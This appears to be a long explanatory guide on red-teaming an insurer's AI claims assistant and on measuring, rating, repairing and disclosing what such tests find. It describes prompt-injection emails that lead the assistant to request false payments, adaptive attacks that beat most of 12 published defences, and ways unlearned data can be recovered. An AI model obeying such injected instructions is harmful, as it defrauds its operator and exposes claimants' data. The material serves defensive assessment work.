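The number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of attacks. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave each attack the same number of calls to the model under test. With five calls, a method that used another model to search for better wording succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 43.5% for simple random variations. With 100 calls, the random variations succeeded 96.0% of the time and the search method 91.5%. The search method also has to run its own model, so it needs more computation for the same number of calls. Still, the curve from one call to 100 is more useful than either endpoint, because a buyer can read off the success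 rate for the number of attempts a real attacker could make.

A single success rate can also hide differences between versions of one attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends reporting the best version's success rate, the average across versions, and the share of tasks that at least one version breaks. If three wordings of an email each work on a different 10% of claims, the best wording succeeds on 10%, but a fraudster who tries all three can succeed on 30%.

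Using one judge for two systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems both succeed 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems, so the measured success rates average 46% and 60%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that applying the same correction to both systems becomes unreliable in such cases. The insurer should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each model it is considering. It should measure them again when it adds a new kind of attack, because judges can fail when the material they assess changes (*A Coin Flip for Safety*, 2026).

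### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks is useful for checking whether an update has made a system worse, but it can't show how the system would fare against someone who studies it. To test this, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent. They used some of the benchmark's office tasks to design the attacks and kept others for the final test. The success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81% for the strongest new one.

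The final tasks were new, so the attacks didn't succeed just because their wording suited the practice tasks. The new attacks also worked in the three other simulated environments. The 81% was measured on a model released in 2024, not a current one, but the jump shows how much a fixed test can miss.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including spotlighting, Microsoft's method of marking text. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. They checked the successful attacks by hand, so a faulty judge doesn't explain the result.

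The attackers were deliberately given plenty of computing power and each defence was tested alone, so the measured success rates don't predict how often an ordinary fraudster would get past several defences at once. They do show that stopping every attack on a published list isn't enough reason for an insurer to buy a filter.

In an adaptive test, the tester rewrites each email in response to the last failure, so her attempts aren't independent. Kaur therefore counts each tester's whole campaign as one trial. Two testers who work separately for two days produce two trials, even if they send 400 emails between them.

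Two trials can still be good evidence if the testers are skilled. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If that campaign finds nothing, the odds that the system is weak fall by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead breaks 85% of acceptable systems, finding nothing lowers those odds by only a third. The insurer can roughly gauge its testers' ability by having them attack a copy of the assistant with its safeguards switched off.

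The team can also start with attacks that worked on more resistant models. In CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, these attacks often worked on less resistant models too, but the reverse was less likely. The team should report these attempts separately from the fixed set and the adaptive campaigns, because an average of the three would depend mostly on how many emails of each kind the team sent.

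### Sampling the insurer's records

The same statistics apply to governance records. Suppose the team picks 40 changes to the system instructions at random and finds that a second person approved all of them. The 95% upper limit on the share without approval is

1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 7%

If the insurer makes several hundred changes a year, 7% could mean dozens of unapproved edits, and the manager's single Friday edit was enough to double the payments. If the insurer made only 60 changes, the sample covers most of them, and the limit falls to two unapproved changes, or about 3%. With only 20 changes left to check, the team might as well read them all.

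The source of the sample matters more than its size. If the team draws its 40 changes from the approval register, it will find no unapproved ones, because the register doesn't include them. Instead, it should compare nightly backups of the instructions, list every difference and sample from that list. The claims department shouldn't choose the sample, and the team should look separately at changes made on Fridays or late at night if it suspects those.

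The team also has to define approval, because a second person may have clicked "approve" after reading a description that didn't match the text. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within their authorised limits, counts the violations that a program can verify, then adds a judge's estimate for the rest. The team can do the same. If a program finds that 4% of the insurer's changes had no second approver, and a reviewer thinks that 10% of the others had a misleading description, the total is 4% + 96% × 10%, or 13.6%. The team should report the 4% as the firm minimum and correct the reviewer's estimate if it knows how often he is wrong.

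Some governance questions don't need a percentage at all.

| Question | Best form of answer |
|---|---|
| Does one named person have authority over the assistant? | Yes or no |
| Can an employee change the live instructions alone? | Yes, after one successful attempt |
| Do the logs record the instructions in force? | Yes or no |
| Can IT restore last month's version? | Yes or no, with the time taken |
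| How many changes had proper approval? | A share, with its upper limit |
| How many payments can staff trace to a person? | A share, with its range |

For the second question, a failed attempt doesn't prove that the answer is no, because the tester may have missed a route. She should list the routes she tried, and IT should check the access settings to confirm that there are no others.

Emergency drills fall between the two kinds of question. If the person on call stops the payments within ten minutes, the insurer knows that she can do it. But by the same formula, one successful drill rules out only failure rates above 95%, and three rule out only rates above 63%. The insurer would need 59 successful drills in a row to bring the limit down to 5%, which is more than a claims department would accept. It will learn more by recording how long each step took and what nearly went wrong.

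## Rating, fixing and disclosing what was found

The red team rates each finding by how hard the attack is and how much harm it does, because the insurer can't decide what to repair first from success rates alone. A 3% chance of losing £450 may matter less than a 0.1% chance that a stranger reads a claimant's medical history.

### Difficulty and consequence

*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), a practical guide from RAND, includes two rating scales. Its threat page, *The AI Threat Landscape* (RAND, 2026), defines three levels on each scale and allows ratings in between, such as moderate-high.

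| Level | Difficulty of the attack | Consequence if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Little skill or money, and tools that anyone can get | No exposed data, no change in the model's behaviour, little effect on users |
| Moderate | Technical expertise, many queries or much computing, some knowledge of the model | Some exposed data, temporary or limited misbehaviour, damaged trust |
| High | Advanced skill, deep access such as the weights, and a way past strong defences | Exposed personal data, lasting or targeted misuse, broken regulations or loss of control |

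RAND applies the scales to whole classes of attack. RAND's *Model Extraction* rates copying a model as low-moderate in difficulty and high in consequence, partly because a thief can use the copy to practise attacks on the original. A red team has to rate the attack on the specific system it is testing. Here the consequence might be low-moderate, because a copy that imitates the insurer's claim letters would do little harm.

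The difficulty scale combines skill with effort. Anyone can write a hostile email, which suggests a low rating, but an attack that works once in 750 emails needs many queries, which suggests a moderate one. The team should put the success rate beside the rating so readers can see the reason for it. A governance weakness may involve no attacker, in which case difficulty means how easily the event can happen. The manager's Friday edit, for example, needed no special skill or access.

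### Where CVSS fits badly

Security teams usually rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces a number from 0 to 10. An assessor records how an attacker reaches the flaw, what privileges the attack needs, and how badly it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability.

CVSS does not measure how often an attack works. The assessor can note that success depends on special conditions, but an email attack that succeeds 3% of the time may get the same score as one that succeeds 90% of the time. CVSS is also designed to score exploitable flaws, so it is of little use for governance weaknesses, such as three departments each thinking another is in charge.

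Rating is also difficult because the harm depends heavily on what the surrounding system can do. OWASP compares a database flaw in a passive reporting tool with the same flaw in an agent that can read the database and email its contents to a competitor. CVSS lets an organisation adjust a score for its own environment, but the adjustment is not automatic.

OWASP's proposed alternative for agents, AIVSS, starts from the CVSS score C and adds an uplift. The assessor gives the system 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors, such as how freely it acts, how powerful its tools are and how long it keeps information. If F is the sum of the ten, then

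uplift = (10 − C) × (F ÷ 10) × T

score = (C + uplift) × M

T is 1 for a weakness that attackers already exploit, 0.97 for one with a working demonstration and 0.5 for a theoretical one. M is 1 with weak safeguards or none, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

Suppose the email weakness has a CVSS score of 5.0. The claims assistant might get full marks on three factors, because it pays without a person's approval, acts on plain language and stores text it retrieves later. With half marks on four others, F is 5. The score is 5 + 5 × 0.5 × 0.97, or 7.4, which OWASP classes as High. A second assessor who gives zero instead of a half on two factors gets 6.9, which is Medium.

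The treatment of safeguards is odder, because even a weakness that could ruin the insurer would be rated Medium if safeguards were strong. C plus the uplift can't exceed 10, and strong safeguards multiply that sum by 0.67, so the score can't exceed 6.7. OWASP calls the multiplier provisional and says it reflects a consensus among the designers and still has to be calibrated. It also warns users not to average scores or rank findings by decimals within a band.

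For an assessment of this size, RAND's two ratings and a success rate are probably more useful than a decimal score. The ten factors are still a good checklist because they help identify a repair. When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of focusing on the technical flaw.

### What each repair leaves behind

| Repair | Use in the claims assistant | What remains |
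|---|---|---|
| Change the surrounding code | The payment tool checks that a claim exists | A model that follows strangers' instructions and can write misleading letters |
| Restrict permissions | The assistant can no longer change bank details | Any harm that its other permissions allow, and extra work for staff |
| Filter inputs or outputs | A detector stops suspicious emails | Reworded attacks, and honest emails stopped by mistake |
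| Retrain | IT fine-tunes the model again without certain letters | Old copies of the weights, and whatever the supplier's model had already learned |
| Remove learned data | A developer adjusts the weights so that the model stops reciting a letter | Often the knowledge itself, in a form that someone can recover |
| Accept the risk | The insurer tolerates some misleading letters | The whole weakness |
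| Withdraw the use | Handlers approve every payment | Weights, logs and backups, and staff who may turn to unapproved tools |

The insurer can combine these. It could remove the payment permission on the day of the finding, add the missing check the following week and then restore the permission.

Many AI weaknesses can't be fully patched, so organisations often have to accept some of the risk. But the average loss per attempt is a poor guide to that risk when an attacker controls the number of attempts. At a 3% success rate and £450 a payment, the insurer loses an average of £13.50 per hostile email, but a fraudster who sends a thousand can expect to collect £13,500.

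The decision to accept a risk should also depend on who bears it. The insurer can choose to risk its own money, but claimants have not agreed to risk having their medical details leaked. Whoever accepts a risk should sign the record and set a date to reconsider it, because flaws marked "accepted" without these steps tend to be ones that nobody got round to fixing.

### Whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it

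A supplier can't repeat months of training each time someone asks it to delete a document. Unlearning is a cheaper approximation, in which a developer adjusts the finished weights to make the model worse on the unwanted text without making it worse at everything else. One simple version chooses weights that minimise

λ × (error on text to keep) − (error on text to forget)

where λ sets how much the developer cares about ordinary performance. This rewards the model for failing to produce the text. It doesn't require the information to be gone.

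Deeb and Roger tested the difference in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They applied unlearning to a set of facts, then fine-tuned the model on some of those facts and asked it about the others. They chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, just as you can't work out one stranger's birthday from another's. Fine-tuning restored 88% of the model's original accuracy on the facts it hadn't been retaught, so most of that knowledge must have survived in the weights.

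Unlearned knowledge can also return without an attacker. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues compressed unlearned models by storing each weight in four bits, a common way to run a model on cheaper hardware. Models unlearned with methods designed to preserve ordinary performance retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge before compression and 83% after. Such methods change the weights only slightly, and rounding can undo a slight change. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, compression rounds both to 0.3.

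These results cover particular methods, and a better one may exist. Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning can look more thorough for facts taught by fine-tuning than for facts from a model's original training, so the 88% may overstate how much of a claim letter would survive unlearning. But on current evidence, a developer can't claim to have deleted information just because the model has stopped answering questions about it.

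Leaving the data out from the start works better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, although they could still use dangerous information in the prompt.

The insurer can fix this more easily than its supplier can. It can delete a letter and fine-tune the supplier's original model again, perhaps overnight, and the new copy will not have been trained on that letter. It must also delete reminders that repeat the letter's text and destroy the old weights, or the exposed details will survive in a backup.

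### Testing the repair

After a repair, the developer usually reruns the attack emails that exposed the weakness, and those attacks usually fail. This proves very little if the developer had the emails while building the repair, as adaptive attacks on 12 published defences showed.

The insurer should therefore keep the old emails as a quick check and give the repaired system to a tester who didn't design the repair. She should know how the repair works, because a determined fraudster may find out, and she should have the same time and access as the original tester. If the original attack took two days to develop, an hour without success is no evidence of improvement. If the repair used unlearning, she should also test the model after compressing its weights and after fine-tuning it on related text, since either can bring the removed knowledge back.

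Retesting also has to check whether the repair made the assistant less useful. Suppose the assistant handled 92 of the team's 100 honest emails correctly before the repair and 85 afterwards. Because the emails are the same, the team can compare the results one by one. Suppose nine went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. If both directions were equally likely, 11 changes would split at least this unevenly about 6.5% of the time. The repair has therefore probably done some damage, but chance could explain the difference.

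The team will learn more from reading the nine new failures than from the percentage. If the failures have nothing obvious in common, they may come from the model's normal variation, and running the same emails again will help to check that. If seven of the nine are in Polish, the new detector is probably blocking honest customers who don't write in English.

A repair can also create a new weakness. For example, if IT starts saving every version of the system instructions, anyone with access to them may see an old fraud threshold.

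### Three finding records

A finding record should let someone who missed the assessment understand the problem, repeat the test and know whom to ask. These three example records use invented results.

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | The model recites a claimant's letter | An email makes the model request a false payment | One employee can change the live instructions alone |
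| Evidence | Her name and the letter's opening line produced her address and injury in 4 of 3,000 attempts, with retrieval off; the supplier's original model didn't predict the text | In 9 of 300 emails the model requested £450 for an invented claim, and the payment service approved all nine | An ordinary claims account changed how letters end; nobody approved the change, and nobody noticed for four days |
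| Difficulty | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Consequence | High | High | Moderate-high |
| Owner | Head of IT | Head of claims | Chief operating officer |
| Repair | Delete the letter and its near-copies, fine-tune again, destroy the old weights | Mark outside text and add a detector; a separate record covers the missing payment check | Require a second approver, save every version, run the honest emails before each change |
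| Retest | Repeat the prompts, write new ones, and compare the letter's probability with those of unused letters | A new tester spends two days on fresh emails, then reruns the honest ones | Try every editing route again, unannounced, including the emergency one |

The first attack rates moderate for difficulty because each success takes about 750 attempts on average. The second rates high for consequence while the payment service trusts the model, and moderate once the service checks each claim. The record should keep both consequence ratings with their dates, so that anyone who later removes the check can see what it was preventing.

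The owner of each finding needs the power to fix it. None of the three departments accepts responsibility for the assistant, so the governance finding goes to an executive above them. She can reassign it once she has decided who owns the system.

### CWE entries and CVE identifiers

The insurer can use two public catalogues, CWE and CVE, to describe its findings to outsiders. A CWE entry describes a type of weakness, while a CVE identifier refers to one instance in one product. For example, CWE-1427 covers the failure to neutralise input that goes into a language model's prompt, and CVE-2025-32711 is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

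MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* lists 17 of the 944 weaknesses in the April 2026 version of CWE. Four are specific to AI, and the other 13 are ordinary flaws that often turn up in AI products, such as missing authorisation and programs with more privileges than they need. The redirected assistant fits CWE-1427, and the payment tool that trusts the model fits CWE-1426, which covers generated output that the software doesn't validate. None of the four AI-specific entries describes a memorised letter or a backdoor.

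Whether a model itself should get a CVE identifier is disputed. In October 2025, a working group on AI told the CVE Board that most issues arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves (CVE Board, 2025). The group was drafting a playbook on when AI flaws qualify for an identifier, with prompt injection and unsafe model loading among its main subjects.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes asking whether a model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether a CVE identifier would help users fix that particular model. NVIDIA answers no to both for nearly every attack. Any model can leak training data or follow a hostile prompt, so giving each model an identifier would only repeat that models have these properties. NVIDIA makes an exception for a model that someone has deliberately backdoored,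 because the bad model is a distinct file that users can look for and remove.

The argument is sound for general properties, but it relies on a comparison with SQL injection, where the fault lies in the application, not the database. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. Prompts have no equivalent, so placing the fault in the application makes the developer responsible for a problem she can only partly fix. NVIDIA also publishes models that would be among those to receive identifiers, although it accepts CVEs for the frameworks it publishes.

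The exception could reasonably be wider. One version of a model may output a person's address when the next version doesn't, and a company running the first version would benefit from an identifier that let it know to upgrade. Accidental memorisation is like a deliberate backdoor in this respect, since both are in a particular file that a supplier can replace.

Alhajjar and colleagues want clear criteria for classifying AI weaknesses and fitting them into existing vulnerability management. This wouldn't require a CVE for every model. New CWE entries could cover memorisation and backdoors as types of weakness, while CVEs could be reserved for applications and identifiable bad files. The insurer's own fine-tuned model needs no public identifier under either view, because nobody else runs it.

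### When one weakness affects many models

The Friday edit concerns the insurer and any customers it paid wrongly, and the memorised letter concerns the claimant and possibly the data protection regulator. But the email that redirects the assistant may work against every company that runs the supplier's model, and against other models.

The insurer should tell the supplier first. If it has permission to try the attack on other models and the attack works, it should then tell their developers. If the fault is in a shared framework, its maintainers need the report as well. The insurer can't reach all the companies that have built products on these models, because it doesn't know who they are. A coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, can contact several suppliers and arrange one publication date.

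Telling more companies about a weakness protects more customers but makes an early leak more likely. The usual compromise is to share the working attack email privately and publish the type of weakness, the affected versions, the success rate and the defences that helped. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing how they extracted training text from ChatGPT. Even when no complete fix is coming, suppliers and their customers can use a notice period to reduce permissions and add checks.

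If a supplier runs the model on its own servers, it can replace the model for everyone at once. Once people have downloaded the weights, the supplier can withdraw the file, publish the hashes of bad versions and release a better one, but it can't delete the copies, switch them off or see how people use them. A search for the original hash will also miss fine-tuned and compressed versions that carry the same weakness.

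The insurer is one of those downstream users, so someone there has to read the supplier's notices, fine-tune the corrected version and repeat the tests. A corrected release can't undo the exposure of personal data in public weights, because anyone who kept the old release still has the address. The supplier therefore has to test for memorised personal data before publishing the weights.

### Reporting incidents

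Incident databases record what has gone wrong, unlike vulnerability catalogues, which list what could. *Position* argues that AI particularly needs incident databases because its weaknesses are often well known, but nobody knows how much attackers use them in practice.

Existing incident databases were a poor source of evidence about attacks on AI systems when researchers counted their entries in June 2024. The OECD's collection had more than 1,000 entries and the AI Incident Database had 691, but both mixed attacks with ethical failures and other harms. The only collection the researchers found that focused on AI security had 32 incidents, and a MITRE scheme for sharing reports had four. These counts are old, and AI incidents have since become much more prominent, but they show how little evidence there was for early claims about which attacks were common.

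Most of the databases relied on news stories and research papers. Companies know more, but details of a model can be trade secrets, and a report may embarrass the company that files it. Anonymous reporting reduces the embarrassment but makes the report harder to check. *Position* proposes a standard form with details of the system, the incident and its effects, in some cases precise enough to reproduce the attack. Its definition of an incident includes potential compromises, so a red team's findings would count. Including them would add to the data, but anyone estimating how often criminals attack would have to separate the tests from the real attacks.

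### Protection for outside researchers

The red team has the insurer's written permission, but someone outside the team who finds the same weakness while pursuing her own claim does not. She may stay silent if reporting it could lead to a lawsuit.

A researcher's legal position depends on the country. Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue the researcher or close their account. It also concerns security flaws, so the position is less clear for someone testing a model for bias or dangerous advice. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, as passed, had no specific defence for good-faith research.

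In 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Their 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, makes three proposals. Researchers would file standard reports and follow agreed rules. Companies would run disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and protect the people who report them. A shared system would pass each report to every developer and user the flaw might affect.

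The third proposal addresses the insurer's problem with its email, but it is the hardest to carry out, since somebody has to pay for the system, decide who receives each report and prevent leaks of working attacks. Legal protection for researchers is easier to provide but limited. A company can promise not to sue, but that doesn't bind a prosecutor or another company whose system the researcher reached by accident. Companies also worry that people misusing a model will claim to be researchers, which is one reason to protect only those who follow published rules and report their findings quickly.

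The insurer can make such a promise for its own systems without waiting for anyone else. It needs to publish an address for reports, say what testing it allows and have somebody read the messages at weekends.
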